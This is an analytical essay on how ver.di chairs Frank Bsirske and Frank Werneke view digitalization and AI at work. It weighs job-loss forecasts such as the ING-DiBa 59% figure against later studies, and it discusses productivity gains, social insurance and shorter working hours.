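# Frank Bsirske and Frank Werneke, chairs of the German union ver.di, on digitalization and AI

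## Who are the two chairs, and how do they see technology?

ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, or United Services Union) is Germany's second-largest trade union, after the metalworkers' IG Metall. Its members work in hospitals, nurseries, public offices, shops, banks, parcel depots, bus companies, newspapers and telecommunications. They numbered about 1.8 million in December 2026, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Verdi-Chef Werneke übt Kritik an Rentenpläne von Arbeitsminister Schweitzer*.

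Frank Bsirske chaired ver.di from March 2001, when five unions merged to form it, until September 2019. Dietl (2019), in *Deeskalieren mit dem Stinkefinger*, counts him among Germany's best-known trade unionists. At Bsirske's last congress as chair, German President Frank-Walter Steinmeier told the delegates that without ver.di and Bsirske the country would probably still have no minimum wage. Jürgen Senge, a delegate, recorded the remark in LabourNet's *ver.di rückt ein kleines Stück nach links* (2019).

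That congress met in Leipzig from 22 to 28 September 2019. On the third day the delegates elected Frank Werneke, the only candidate, with 92.7% of the vote. Four years later he won re-election with 92.47%, according to Salidarnast's *A representative of Belarusian trade unions took part in the ver.di congress* (2023).

Werneke started out in the printing trade. He was born near Bielefeld in 1967, joined the printers' union in 1983 and trained as a packaging mechanic. By 1998 he sat on the executive of IG Medien, one of the unions that later merged into ver.di, where his responsibilities included vocational training and technology. He became deputy chair of ver.di in 2002, responsible for the media department and later for the union's finances, according to ver.di's *Kandidat*innen für den Bundesvorstand*. He had therefore dealt with technology as a union official long before he became chair,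 in an industry that was steadily losing jobs.

### How a German union gets its way

A union like ver.di can influence how an employer uses technology in several ways. It can negotiate a collective agreement, which is a binding contract with one employer or a whole employers' association, and it can strike to get one. For example, ver.di has a collective agreement with IBM on protecting employees' health.

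The works council is the main actor inside a private workplace. All employees elect it, union members or not, and it is legally separate from the union, though many council members belong to ver.di and rely on its advice. Staff councils do the same job in public offices. These councils have co-determination rights, meaning the employer cannot make certain decisions without them. A motion in the Bundestag (2020) traced the institution to a 1920 statute and called for an "update" for digital change. An annotated model agreement on AI from RUB/IGM, a joint office of the Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, notes that both the German Works Constitution Act and the EU's AI Act rely on employers to inform and involve the workforce early.

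Many workplaces have no works council, and a recent German statute meant to modernise the councils does nothing for workplaces without one. The OECD reports that employee representatives welcome the statute in principle but find it insufficient, both for this reason and because it falls short of what co-determination over AI requires. Collective agreements have a similar coverage problem because employers increasingly dislike them, as USF's *Ver.di* notes in its account of the 2019 congress. The remaining option is to lobby for legislation, which binds everyone, and much of Bsirske's work on digitalization was lobbying.

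### The inventory of the possible

Bsirske set out his view of technology most fully on 10 June 2015, when he opened a ver.di conference on digitalization in Berlin. The text is in ver.di's *Gute Arbeit und Digitalisierung* (2015), a collection of essays, speeches and declarations.

Bsirske borrowed his central image from the French historian Fernand Braudel, who wrote of an "inventory of the possible". In Bsirske's view, a new technology adds options to this inventory but does not determine which of them a society takes up, or in what form. Information technology might serve the great majority or only people who are already privileged. It might spread wealth and widen participation, or it might perfect control and entrench existing power. He thought these outcomes were open at the outset and therefore a matter for politics.

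He immediately qualified this. The people who had so far made the most use of digital tools, he said, had little time for dignity, self-determination, solidarity or decent work. His best example came from a staff meeting, where an employee showed him a written warning, the step before dismissal, for being inactive twice within five minutes. Bsirske was more astonished that the employer had acted on this information than that it could now measure it. The same device could have helped the employee find goods faster, but somebody had decided to use its data for discipline.

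The same ver.di volume offers some evidence for the gloomier half of the argument, from a 2015 survey of the union's own representatives on works councils, staff councils and supervisory boards. Of these, 70% said digital innovation meant employees had to be reachable more of the time, 57% saw a greater threat to employees' personal rights, and 37% saw more insecure employment. These are the impressions of committed trade unionists, so they are weak evidence of how common the harms were. A broader survey by the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), to which ver.di belongs, gave a more mixed result. Employees who could do work from home at short notice had more say over their work, but they also did more unpaid work and more often felt rushed. This fits Bsirske's image rather well, since employees had a real option but got it on poor terms.

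Bsirske ended the speech by answering a question from a recent church congress about why people build machines that think for them. His rule of thumb was to build such machines when they help people decide more wisely and live better. He later played on Braudel's phrase in the title of a chapter he wrote for a handbook on AI in the workplace.

### "What can be digitalized will be"

Ingo Kramer, then president of the employers' confederation BDA, said in 2014 that everything in the economy that can be digitalized will be. Bsirske answered him in a chapter he wrote with Monika Brandl for the ver.di volume. Brandl chaired the union's council and the central works council of Deutsche Telekom.

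Brandl and Bsirske write that people make digitalization and other people live with the results; it is not an actor itself. Any technology allows alternatives, so people have to choose among them. For example, neither an order from above nor supposed technical necessity should settle whether every service in nursing care goes digital. They also argue that someone always regulates, even if it is only the market or a dominant company such as Google or Amazon, so the useful questions are who regulates, by what means and with what effect.

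This is a good reply to Kramer's sentence if the sentence is a claim about technology, but a weaker one if it is a forecast about competition. A parcel company whose rivals have automated their depots may have few alternatives left, even if the technology allows them in principle, and its works council cannot change this. A statute or an industry-wide collective agreement can, because it binds all the rivals at once. Brandl and Bsirske do call for developing laws and collective agreements as well as workplace agreements. Their premise therefore depends on the union having enough strength, or enough allies in government, to get such rules.

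The BDA did not want them, and argued in a position paper on the opportunities of digitalization that more regulation would not make the change succeed. Lothar Schröder, the ver.di board member for telecommunications and IT, complains in the volume's foreword that in this paper the BDA rejected nearly everything the union had asked for. He says the employers favoured further training, so long as staff did it in their free time, and opposed a right to be unreachable after work. Schröder was summarising an opponent's paper that he disliked, but the two sides were plainly far apart.

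### Good Work as the standard

ver.di's standard for choosing from the inventory is Good Work (*Gute Arbeit*), meaning jobs that are secure, fairly paid and healthy, and that workers help to shape. The union began its Good Work initiative in 2007, according to Nadine Müller (2014), who worked in its department for innovation and Good Work. A right to Good Work entered its declaration of principles in 2010.

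The DGB measures the standard by regularly surveying employees about their conditions and converting the answers into an index from 0 to 100, on which anything below 50 counts as bad work. In the edition that Brandl and Bsirske cite, income and work intensity both scored 47. Brandl and Bsirske put most weight on participation, though. They want employees to have a say first at their own desk or counter, then in the company and then in the economy at large, because they believe that cushioning the effects of a finished system will not lead to good digital work.

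They also insist that the union is not fighting a defensive battle. Digital technology can make heavy work lighter and let people choose where they work. Brandl and Bsirske want to turn such gains into binding rights. But they admit that managements mostly introduce digital systems together with cuts, and that resistance is then often the right response.

### Declarations with two ministries

This premise led ver.di to work with the government. On 11 September 2014, Bsirske and Sigmar Gabriel, the Social Democratic economics minister, signed a joint declaration on good work and good services in the digital age. They undertook to shape the change in the interest of employees and consumers, and agreed that business processes should respect people's control over their own data from the design stage. ver.di promised to open talks with employers in the service industries that digitalization was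 changing most, and the government promised to accompany those talks. The declaration also called for an investment-friendly regulatory framework, which employers could also have agreed to.

ver.di issued a declaration of its own on the same day, which makes it possible to see what the partnership cost. Alone, the union demanded an enforceable right for employees to do part of their work at a place of their choosing, more co-determination when companies move work outside or abroad, and legal minimum conditions for people who find jobs through online platforms. The joint text has none of this in so concrete a form. It offers dialogue.

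The second declaration, issued with the labour ministry under Andrea Nahles, came out on 10 June 2015, the day of Bsirske's speech. It goes further than the first, saying that employees must take part in designing and introducing new technology and backing a right to return from part-time work to one's earlier hours, which the governing parties had already agreed on. On occupational health, the declaration gives separate positions: the ministry pointed to a research project, while ver.di wanted a stronger law. Bsirske told the conference that the declaration focused on, among other things, an employee data protection law, but its passage on data calls only for up-to-date employee data protection. In the same speech, he regretted that the coalition had not started work on a separate law.

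Four years later AI had become the main subject. On 21 and 22 May 2019 the union held a congress at its Berlin headquarters called "Artificial intelligence: who is steering whom?", where Bsirske gave the welcome. According to ver.di's *Programm Digitalisierungskongress 2019* (2019), one workshop tried out a prototype that helps hospital staff draw up their shift rosters together. Another examined software from the Munich company Tawny, which said it could compute employees' moods from biometric data and had tested this to find out who was in the right state for a sales call. A further session covered tools with which employers hoped to predict strikes. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI whose president gave a keynote speech, praised ver.di's position as forward-looking, though a guest speaker's organisation would be expected to be polite. The guest list is more informative, since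 the closing panel brought together the labour minister Hubertus Heil, Iris Plöger of the industry federation BDI, and Werneke, then still deputy chair.

### The charge of conceding too much

Parts of the left had long disliked this closeness. When delegates re-elected Bsirske in September 2015, at a congress that Chancellor Angela Merkel addressed, *Germany* (2015) accused ver.di of helping governments attack public employees. The article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS), which is hostile to established unions in general.

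After the 2019 congress, Helga Müller (2019) reported in *Bundeskongress ver.di* that the delegates' only demands on digitalization were more co-determination over its implementation and regulated use of the new technology. She saw this as the old logic of social partnership, in which German unions and employers settle matters by agreement, and thought it would do little for workforces facing job cuts and a faster pace of work.

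If Müller's report of the resolution is accurate, she has a point, and Bsirske's own premise strengthens it. He and Brandl had said that *what* a company digitalizes is as open to decision as *how*. A say over implementation covers only the how, so the employer still decides whether to introduce the system at all.

The congress departed from the old course more than Müller's article suggests. On several important questions, LabourNet reports, delegates overruled the committee that screens motions. They voted by 439 to 390 to work towards abolishing agency labour, and by a large majority for a union-wide debate on a 30-hour week. Müller noted that not all the resolutions were known when her article went to press.

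Brandl and Bsirske had already given the union's answer to this kind of attack in their 2015 chapter. They welcomed the government's talk of a new social compromise, but added that the two sides can only negotiate one after both have stated their positions clearly. ver.di did state its position, in a separate declaration in 2014. It is less clear that it got enough in return, since by June 2015 it had mostly got promises to keep talking. Müller proposes mass political strikes instead, but her own evidence weakens the case for them. She estimates that the union has lost about 900,000 members since its founding and concedes that many of its industries are hard to organise.

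### Does Werneke share the premise?

Judging by press coverage of his election, Werneke said little about technology at first. According to Müller, Werneke's inaugural speech covered the decline of collective bargaining, a minimum wage of 12 euros, climate change and the rise of the right. The Berlin daily taz highlighted his call to rebuild the economy and society along ecological lines. Neither account mentions digitalization, although USF lists it among the subjects the congress discussed.

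The union's work under Werneke suggests continuity. In December 2020 ver.di and IBM's German subsidiary published a joint study of AI at work (Fregin, Levels and colleagues, 2020) in *Künstliche Intelligenz* and presented it as a project of social partnership. In an undated paper on public administration, for which Werneke's deputy Christine Behle took responsibility, ver.di applies the 2015 argument to government offices. The union argues that employees usually know the work better than planners at a digital drawing board, and that the many failed top-down projects prove it.

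Disagreeing would in any case have set Werneke apart from the German labour movement, which widely shared the premise by February 2026. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) ran under the headline that technology must serve people, and called for new rules on co-determination so that it would. Werneke had also sat on that closing panel in May 2019, four months before his election, to discuss with a minister and an industry lobbyist which AI projects they should take on together. He probably would not have accepted the seat if he thought the outcome was already fixed.

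## How many jobs do they expect to be lost?

Bsirske cited a bank's very large figure for job losses while questioning it. Werneke lists shrinking industries instead of giving a number. In a November 2026 interview, he said one could only speculate about what the German labour market will look like.

### The warning of January 2015

Bsirske warned of job losses at the end of 2014, and German newspapers reported his remarks in early January. He said that digitalization threatened whole occupational fields and that the question was how far "an automation of thinking will follow the automation of muscle power", as LA Indymedia (2015) translates him. He also thought it risky to trust that enough replacement jobs would appear by themselves, according to *Head of Verdi Bsirske warns of job cuts through digitization* (2015), a machine-translated copy of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung's report.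 In that copy, "all professions" are under threat, which is a much bigger claim and probably a mistranslation of his remark about whole occupational fields.

In his speech of 10 June 2015, Bsirske cited a study by the German bank ING-DiBa, according to which advancing technology threatened 18.3 million of the 30.9 million jobs covered, or 59%, "in their present form". Earlier in the speech he quoted the MIT economist Andrew McAfee, who thought a largely automated economy possible within our lifetimes and would not rule out structural mass unemployment on the way there.

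### Where the 59% comes from

*Die Roboter kommen*, by the ING-DiBa economists Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, takes all its research on what machines can do from a 2013 study of the United States by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne.

Frey and Osborne had asked robotics experts at an Oxford workshop which occupations machines could already take over, given clear instructions and enough data. They kept the 70 occupations on which the experts were sure, each labelled automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to these 70, using nine characteristics that reflect tasks that are hard for machines, such as handling objects in untidy surroundings, being creative or negotiating. The model gave each of the remaining 632 occupations a probability. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) explain in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* that this is the probability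 that the experts would have called the occupation automatable, not the probability that anyone loses a job.

Brzeski and Burk applied the probabilities to Germany using conversion tables between American, international and German job codes, and took averages where the codes did not match. This left 369 German occupations, which account for 81% of employees. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its probability and added up the results. For example, 2.15 million office and secretarial workers with a probability of 89% make 1.9 million threatened jobs, while 241,500 doctors and dentists make 3,100.

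The 59% is an average probability, weighted by the size of each occupation, so nobody could say which 3,100 doctors are meant. Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States is instead the share of employees in occupations with a probability above 70%. An occupation with 100,000 people and a probability of 60% adds 60,000 jobs to ING-DiBa's total but none to Frey and Osborne's. When Bonin and his co-authors counted German employees using Frey and Osborne's method, they got 42%.

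The threatened occupations closely resembled those of ver.di's members. Office workers came first, followed by 1.5 million unskilled jobs in post, delivery and warehouses, 1.2 million in sales and 1.1 million in cleaning. The figure was 12% for professionals with degrees and 11% for managers. ING-DiBa's press release (2015) gave a timeframe of ten to twenty years.

Despite their headline number, Brzeski and Burk expected a gradual transition, partly because many robots were still too expensive. They also expected new jobs, especially in IT. But they thought it unrealistic that people displaced by robots could simply move to other fields.

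### Why other studies found 12% or 15%

The report by Bonin and his co-authors for the labour ministry is dated 14 April 2015, about two weeks before the ING-DiBa study. They objected mainly that machines take over tasks, not occupations, and that two people with the same job title often do different things. So they transferred the American probabilities again, this time using the tasks people actually did at their workplaces. The share of jobs with a high probability of automation fell to 12% in Germany and 9% in the United States, probably because people in occupations rated as high-risk also do things that are hard to automate.

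Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, used no American data for *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar*. They started from the agency's own database, which lists some 8,000 requirements for about 3,900 occupations, and judged three times independently whether a computer could already meet each requirement. They counted sorting products and calculating as replaceable, but not managing and advising. About 15% of employees worked in occupations where computers could do more than 70% of the core tasks. Only some 130,000 people worked in occupations where computers could do everything.

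The two low figures, 12% and 15%, are close together partly by chance. Dengler and Matthes measured what computers could already do, so their 15% cannot refute a forecast for the next twenty years. They scored bus drivers at zero because no bus could yet drive itself through ordinary traffic, whereas Brzeski and Burk put drivers as a group at 55%. The 12% is the better test of the ING-DiBa figure because it starts from the same American probabilities and covers the same period.

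All these studies measure technical potential. Jobs may still survive because an employer finds the machine too expensive, the law forbids it, or staff use the time saved for other work. Bonin and his co-authors add that technical experts typically overestimate what technology can do, and that Frey and Osborne explicitly did not consider new jobs.

### Bsirske's argument

Bsirske said that one must of course question the method of such studies, but he did not say what was wrong with it. The 12% figure would have helped him here. It came from a report for the labour ministry, which was ver.di's partner in that day's declaration.

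He argued that the trend should still be taken seriously because ver.di knew of quite a few companies in its industries that planned to cut thousands of jobs. The speech as printed in the ver.di volume gives Deutsche Telekom as an example. These plans are better evidence than the 59% in one respect, since companies had actually made them. But a union leader hears mostly about job cuts at companies where the union has members, while new jobs tend to appear at firms where it has none yet, so a union chair's view is likely to be too pessimistic.

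Bsirske then addressed the strongest objection, raised by researchers, that the total amount of work in society has eventually risen after every great technological upheaval so far. He did not quite accept this, but argued that even if it were true, the balance of jobs could still be "drastically" negative in the short and medium term. He recalled the revolt of the Silesian weavers and the English machine-breakers, who gained little from the increase in work that came later.

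I think this is the sound part of the speech, and it needs no percentage at all.

The claim is also hard to prove wrong, because Bsirske did not say how large the loss would be or when it would happen. Later in the speech he was less careful, and treated the 59% as a forecast of how much human labour technology could save. In *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt und neue Arbeitszeitpolitik*, Prahl quotes him elsewhere asking what the net effect on jobs would be once digital technology had spread further through the economy.

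### ver.di's economists disagree with the number

Eighteen months after the speech, economists in Bsirske's own department at ver.di criticized the job-loss studies. ver.di's *Digitaler Kapitalismus ohne Arbeit?* (2016) lists the ING-DiBa study among those to treat with caution. The economists argued that unemployment is caused by politics and economic crises, not technology. They pointed out that the number of people in work in Germany kept reaching new records.

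Their best argument is arithmetic. A country's output equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers, so total hours of work shrink only if output per hour grows faster than output. If half of all jobs disappeared over twenty years while output stayed the same, output per hour would have to double, which takes growth of 3.5% a year (1.035 to the power of 20 is 1.99). German productivity grew by almost 4% a year in the 1970s, but had grown by only about 1% a year since 2000. Even the forecast that half of all jobs would disappear therefore implied a return to roughly the productivity growth of the 1970s. If 59% of jobs disappeared, output per hour would have to grow by about 4.6% a year over twenty years, or by more than 9% a year over ten.

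The economists thought 1.5% a year was more realistic. When machines make one industry very productive, its share of all work shrinks, and work that is harder to automate counts for more in the average. They cited a projection that 42.7 million people would be in work in 2030, the same number as in 2014.

The economists' formula implies that the comparison with the 1970s is reassuring only if output grows about as fast as productivity. They knew this, and warned that mass unemployment could follow if companies and the rich put their gains into financial assets instead of real investment. They agreed with Bsirske that jobs were directly at risk in many of ver.di's industries, but disagreed with him about how many would be lost in total and why.

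### Werneke in November 2026

In an interview with Marks (2026) for the Funke group's newspapers, *KI verändert die Arbeitswelt rasant*, Werneke said the use of AI was already removing jobs in many workplaces and occupations. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung*, he named banks, insurers, telecommunications companies, call centres and IT companies, where ver.di was seeing a continuous reduction in jobs.

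Werneke said that almost every job was changing, perhaps at a speed that "we" had not imagined two or three years earlier. His surprise at the pace is the clearest sign of how his view developed. ver.di's members in the industry had expected trouble. The DGB reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 13,000 people in information and communications technology, 45.4% said AI had raised their risk of losing their job.

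Werneke did not predict mass unemployment. Germany's ageing population means employers have many posts to refill, and he left open whether this would make up for the jobs lost. He also saw a benefit in handing dull, repetitive tasks to AI, because the remaining work could become more demanding and more valued. He made a firm commitment only on dismissals, saying that ver.di wanted to prevent those caused by AI.

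### What has happened to employment

The IAB has kept updating Dengler and Matthes's measure, the share of employees in occupations where technology could do at least 70% of the tasks. It rose from about 15% in 2013 to 34% in 2019 and 38% in 2022. This rapid growth in technical potential gives those who found the 59% figure absurd in 2015 reason to reconsider.

Jobs did not disappear at anything like that rate. *Künstliche Intelligenz: Potenzielle Effekte für den deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that employment had not fallen even in the more replaceable occupations, though it tended to grow more slowly there. This counts heavily against reading the 59% as a forecast of job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Werneke's claims, because the study it cites for this finding dates from 2020, before the chatbots.

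Zika and colleagues modelled fifteen years of wider AI use and compared the result with a Germany that continues on its present course. Total employment ends up about the same, but some 1.6 million jobs either disappear or are created. Demand for labour is higher at first, while data centres are built and data is prepared, then slightly lower in the middle years, and recovers as new kinds of business appear. The dip is consistent with Bsirske's argument but far smaller than the "drastic" one he thought possible. However, the recovery depends largely on the assumption that the new businesses will come, and the researchers offer the scenario as a guide to orders of magnitude, not as a prediction.

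Their work supports Werneke's point about demography. Even without the AI scenario, they expect 4.0 million jobs to be lost and 3.1 million to be created between 2023 and 2040, mainly because fewer people will be available to work. When the workforce is shrinking, a job loss need not leave someone unemployed. But a bank clerk may not be able to fill the vacancy left by a retiring nurse, as Brzeski and Burk worried in 2015.

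The evidence on Werneke's five industries is thinner. In finance, about half of establishments used generative AI in 2025, compared with 24% across the whole economy, according to IAB's *Verbreitung von KI nach Betriebsgröße, Betriebsalter und Branchen* (2026). There are signs of weaker demand for IT workers. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), by the Halle economic research institute IWH, shows that vacancies fell more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations than in others. More software developers were looking for work than in 2023, especially highly qualified ones. The institute could not tell whether AI, the weak economy or something else was responsible, and it saw no sign that AI would destroy jobs on a massive scale in the short term.

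IT is also where the forecasts have looked least reliable. Brzeski and Burk rated most IT jobs as fairly safe in 2015, and in Zika and colleagues' scenario, IT and information services have 110,000 more jobs after fifteen years than they would otherwise. Werneke sees IT companies cutting jobs now. The forecasts and his observation could both be right if companies cut jobs first and new business comes later.

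### Cuts because of AI, and cuts in the hope of it

Werneke attributed the job losses to the use of AI. In February 2026, the DGB had given a reason to be careful with such statements. It cited a survey of 1,006 executives worldwide, in which 60% had already cut jobs purely because they expected AI to have effects later, which the DGB called a bet. Only 2% attributed cuts to AI already in operation. The DGB added that companies can justify job cuts to the public and the stock market more easily by attributing them to AI, and that doing so can hide management's own failures.

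Some of these bets have gone wrong. The Swedish payments company Klarna cut its staff by 40%, then began hiring again after the quality of its service collapsed. The DGB also warned that the survey mostly reflects countries with weaker labour law than Germany's. The DGB's argument suits the unions, since a works council can more easily oppose a job cut based on a guess.

German evidence suggests that some of the losses are real. IG Metall surveyed works councils in 2,600 companies; 20% reported that AI had reduced jobs and 4% that it had added them. IG Metall cautioned that these figures do not show the net change in jobs, since each company counts once however many jobs it cuts. Works councils also cannot always know whether a manager who blames AI for job cuts is right.

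The cause of job losses is especially hard to establish in the industries Werneke names, because several were shrinking long before generative AI. Online banking was already reducing bank staff when Bsirske gave his warning, and he cited Telekom's cuts as an example in 2015. Werneke is probably right that these industries are losing jobs, since ver.di negotiates with many of the employers, but neither his examples nor the vacancy figures show how many of those losses AI caused.

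His aim of preventing dismissals may be easier to achieve than it sounds, but may also protect fewer people. Böckler Impuls (2017) reports a study of industrial robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014. The robots eliminated 275,000 industrial jobs because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed staff. About as many new jobs appeared in services over the same period. If AI follows this pattern, a bank can shrink for years without dismissals by not replacing people who retire. A ban on AI dismissals would protect its present staff, who can vote for the works council, but would not help the trainees it no longer takes on. Even that protection is in dispute. In October 2026 the private banks refused to negotiate with the unions over protection from AI, according to dpa-AFX's *Banken wollen nicht über KI-Schutz und Freizeit verhandeln* (2026).

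## Who should get the productivity gains, and should people work less?

In his June 2015 speech, Bsirske said that if machines could do 59% of human labour within 10 to 20 years, Germany could produce its present goods and services with drastically less effort. People could spend the time saved on things they found worthwhile, including leisure. But if the gains only raised profits, he expected unemployment and insecurity for many. He quoted the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff, who had warned of an "economy of contempt".

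### What the 59% would mean for the working week

Bsirske did not make the following calculation. If output stayed the same and machines took over 59% of the work, 41% would be left for people. If they shared it equally, a 40-hour week would fall to about 16 hours, and output per hour worked would have to rise to 2.44 times its old level (1 divided by 0.41).

Output per hour has not risen by anything like this much. The ten-year version of the forecast ended in 2025. Employment had not fallen, so such a rise would have more than doubled the German economy unless people had cut their hours drastically, and neither happened. The twenty-year version requires growth of 4.6% a year, which would put output per hour 64% above its 2015 level by now. At the roughly 1% a year that ver.di's economists had reported, it would be only 12% higher, and would then have to grow by 9% a year until 2035 to catch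 up.

Bsirske also counted all the work in threatened jobs as work that machines could do. A job can change and still fill most of a person's week. If machines took over a third of the work in each threatened job and nothing elsewhere, they would remove about 20% of all work, and the 40-hour week would shrink to 32 hours. Over twenty years, this would require productivity growth of only 1.1% a year, roughly what Germany already had.

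So ordinary productivity growth makes a better case for shorter hours. After twenty years of growth at the economists' 1.5% a year, people could earn the same real weekly pay in just under 30 hours instead of 40. At 1% a year, they would need almost 33 hours. These cuts are large, but they would use up the whole gain, so real weekly pay would not rise for twenty years.

### How to spend the digitalization dividend

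Besides shorter working hours, Bsirske proposed skimming off part of the digitalization dividend, the extra income that digital technology yields, to raise ordinary people's incomes and expand social services. He chose social services because automation threatens them less than logistics or retail. ver.di was then campaigning for better pay in social work and childcare, and he said this dispute was partly about digitalization.

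The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A country that needs fewer cashiers can afford more nursery teachers, but a retailer keeps the savings from its automatic checkouts, while a town has to pay for the nursery. Only a tax or something similar can move that money to the town. Bsirske criticised "neoliberal tax policy" in passing but said he would not go into detail, so he left out the part that employers would have opposed most.

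In 2016, the economists in his department made more specific demands. They wanted wages to rise at least as fast as productivity and prices combined, and the state to tax IT companies' profits properly. They wrote that Amazon paid less than 1% tax on its profits in Europe. They also saw higher wages as a way to protect jobs, because people who earn more buy more, and companies need staff to produce what they buy.

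These aims compete for the same money, and Bsirske did not rank them. Wages make up about two-thirds of German national income, so if hourly pay keeps pace with productivity, employees get about two-thirds of the gain. They can take it as higher pay or as shorter hours at the same pay. The money for nurseries then has to come from the remaining third or from employees' taxes.

He did not trust the market to create enough replacement jobs in time, either. He adopted the idea of the American economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that taxes, rules and competitions should favour machines that extend human abilities over machines that replace them. A ministry would struggle to tell the two apart, because the same machine can do both. A scanner that helps warehouse workers find goods faster also lets the company manage with fewer workers.

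Bsirske also made a more practical proposal, subsidised part-time work for training. Employees reduce their hours to learn something new, and a subsidy replaces part of the pay they lose. He called the Austrian version pioneering. The employers' confederation preferred that people retrain in their free time, and the scheme would spare them that. But low-paid workers would find it hardest to get by when the subsidy covers only part of their lost pay, and ING-DiBa rated many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning and warehouse work, as highly exposed.

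### Freelancers, robots and social insurance

German social insurance depends mainly on contributions from wages. Bsirske worried about companies replacing employees with freelancers or with crowdworkers, who pick up single tasks through online platforms. He and Brandl explain in the ver.di volume that clients generally pay no social contributions for these workers unless they belong to the artists' insurance fund. So a company can save money by outsourcing a job even if the freelancer is no more efficient than the employee was.

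In the speech, Bsirske wanted only to examine whether levies on clients as well as employers could make social insurance more secure. In the chapter with Brandl, he went further and argued that everyone who works should belong to the system and that the clients of freelancers and crowdworkers must help pay for it. This would remove at least part of the incentive to outsource. In their joint declaration, the labour ministry and ver.di promised only to work together on new forms of protection for the self-employed.

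Bsirske's levy would charge companies for the labour they buy, unlike a robot tax, which would charge them for the machines they own. He did not propose a robot tax in the speech, and his economists rejected the idea in 2016. They wrote that machines do not pay taxes, so their owners would have to. They also found the idea politically inconsistent, because its supporters assume that nobody can stop profits from growing enormously at the expense of wages, yet expect the state to be able to tax those profits heavily. The economists thought unions should defend wages instead.

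This argument is weaker in industries where ver.di has few members. A parliament might well tax the profits of a company that no union can force to raise pay.

Employers do not want a robot tax either. vbw's *Robotersteuer, Wertschöpfungsabgabe und Grundeinkommen* (2018), a position paper by the Bavarian business association, accepts that people's fears for their jobs and social protection deserve a serious answer, but argues that new instruments of redistribution are the wrong answer.

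Social insurance may not need a new source of money. A Swiss government report on admin.ch points out that contributions can hold steady even when wages take a smaller share of national income, if that income grows enough. For example, if national income grows by 20% while the wage share drops from two-thirds to 60%, total wages still rise by 8%. Without growth, the same drop would cut total wages, and with them contributions, by a tenth. Whether social insurance needs new funding therefore depends on productivity growth, which Germany has lacked.

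In all his own proposals, Bsirske assumes that most people will keep earning their living through work. He does not call in his speech for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. His economists mention it only briefly, as one of the ideas that come back whenever people fear that work is running out.

### Is there a fixed amount of work to share?

Many economists dislike the idea of sharing out work because the amount of work is not fixed. ver.di's own economists write that when productivity rises, real incomes can rise too, and people buy more. Companies also invent new products, which somebody has to make. Otherwise, they write, two centuries of productivity growth would have eliminated most jobs in the rich countries long ago. The labour economist Enzo Weber applied this to AI in Deutschlandfunk's *KI ersetzt Jobs* (2026), saying that people must now take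 on tasks for which there used to be no resources. And since the German workforce is ageing, employers may need all the working hours they can get.

Bsirske argued that shorter hours had often been decisive in giving employees their share of large productivity gains and in fighting unemployment. In October 2014 the *Economist*, which is not sympathetic to unions, wrote that economists frown on sharing out work but conceded that it had worked with some success, at least temporarily. Bsirske called this British understatement.

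People who can produce more per hour may prefer an afternoon off to a pay rise, however much work there is. The economists' objection applies only to the separate claim that shorter hours save jobs. Whether they do depends on demand and on what the shorter hours cost the employer. Bsirske gave no figures for the jobs that earlier cuts in hours had saved.

In 1984, in Germany's best-known fight over working hours, thousands of metal and printing workers struggled for weeks to cut the working week from 40 hours to 35 for the same weekly pay, as *Mehr Zeit zum Leben, Lieben, Lachen* recounts on the history site of the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. Such a change raises hourly pay by 14%. If output per hour also rises by 14%, the employer's costs per unit stay the same, but the existing staff can still do all the work, so the employer doesn't need to hire anyone. If output per hour does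 not rise, the employer needs more people and each unit costs more to produce.

In the first case the shorter week can still save jobs, because without it the employer could produce the same amount with one-eighth fewer people. This fits Bsirske's proposal to use "intelligent" cuts in hours to contain job losses. Such cuts have become harder to win because productivity grows more slowly. Companies gained the necessary 14% in about three and a half years when productivity grew by almost 4% a year, as it did in the 1970s, but at 1% a year they need more than thirteen years.

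### Short full-time and the push for longer days

Bsirske preferred short full-time (*kurze Vollzeit*), a working week that is shorter than today's full-time week but still counts as full-time. He recommended it mainly because it would make it easier to combine a job with a family. He did not say how many hours it should be or whether pay should stay the same, and the cost depends almost entirely on pay. Cutting the week from 40 to 32 hours at the same weekly pay makes each hour 25% more expensive, while at the same hourly pay workers would earn about as much as in a part-time job.

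Ver.di's delegates voted in 2019 for a debate on a 30-hour week, but the national argument has since moved towards longer days. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to allow a weekly limit on working time in place of the eight-hour day, which the unions strongly resisted, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Acht-Stunden-Tag oder Wochenarbeitszeit*. In *Änderungen am 8-Stunden-Tag*, Koch (2026) reported in June on a bill from the Social Democratic labour minister, Bärbel Bas, that would give companies more room to agree longer working days, with a warning in the headline that 60-hour weeks would become possible.

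Before the autumn pay talks, metal employers in Baden-Württemberg were trying to get rid of even the 35-hour week, as Poelchau (2026) reported in August in *Vorstoß für längeres Arbeiten*. The unions reply that employees do not want this. The DGB confederation says in *Hände weg vom 8-Stunden-Tag!*, its campaign against the government's plans, that 53% of employees would rather work shorter hours. This figure is a good argument against longer days, but a weaker one for short full-time, since people who would like to work less may not be willing to earn less.

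Bsirske had asked for employees to get a share of what the technology adds, but collective agreements on digitalization have mostly protected what employees already have instead. For *Digitalisierung und Tarifpolitik*, Dittmar, Böhnke and Nguyen (2023) interviewed negotiators and read agreements across the industries that the DGB's unions cover. They found rules on job security, pay protection and training, and newer ones on mobile work. Parts of the public administration and the railways had comprehensive agreements, banks and insurers had rules on single topics, and some industries had nothing.

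### Werneke on the benefits of AI

Werneke joined the printers' union the year before the 1984 strikes over working hours. Yet in Unternehmen-Heute's version of his November 2026 interview, he discussed AI without mentioning shorter hours or how to share productivity gains.

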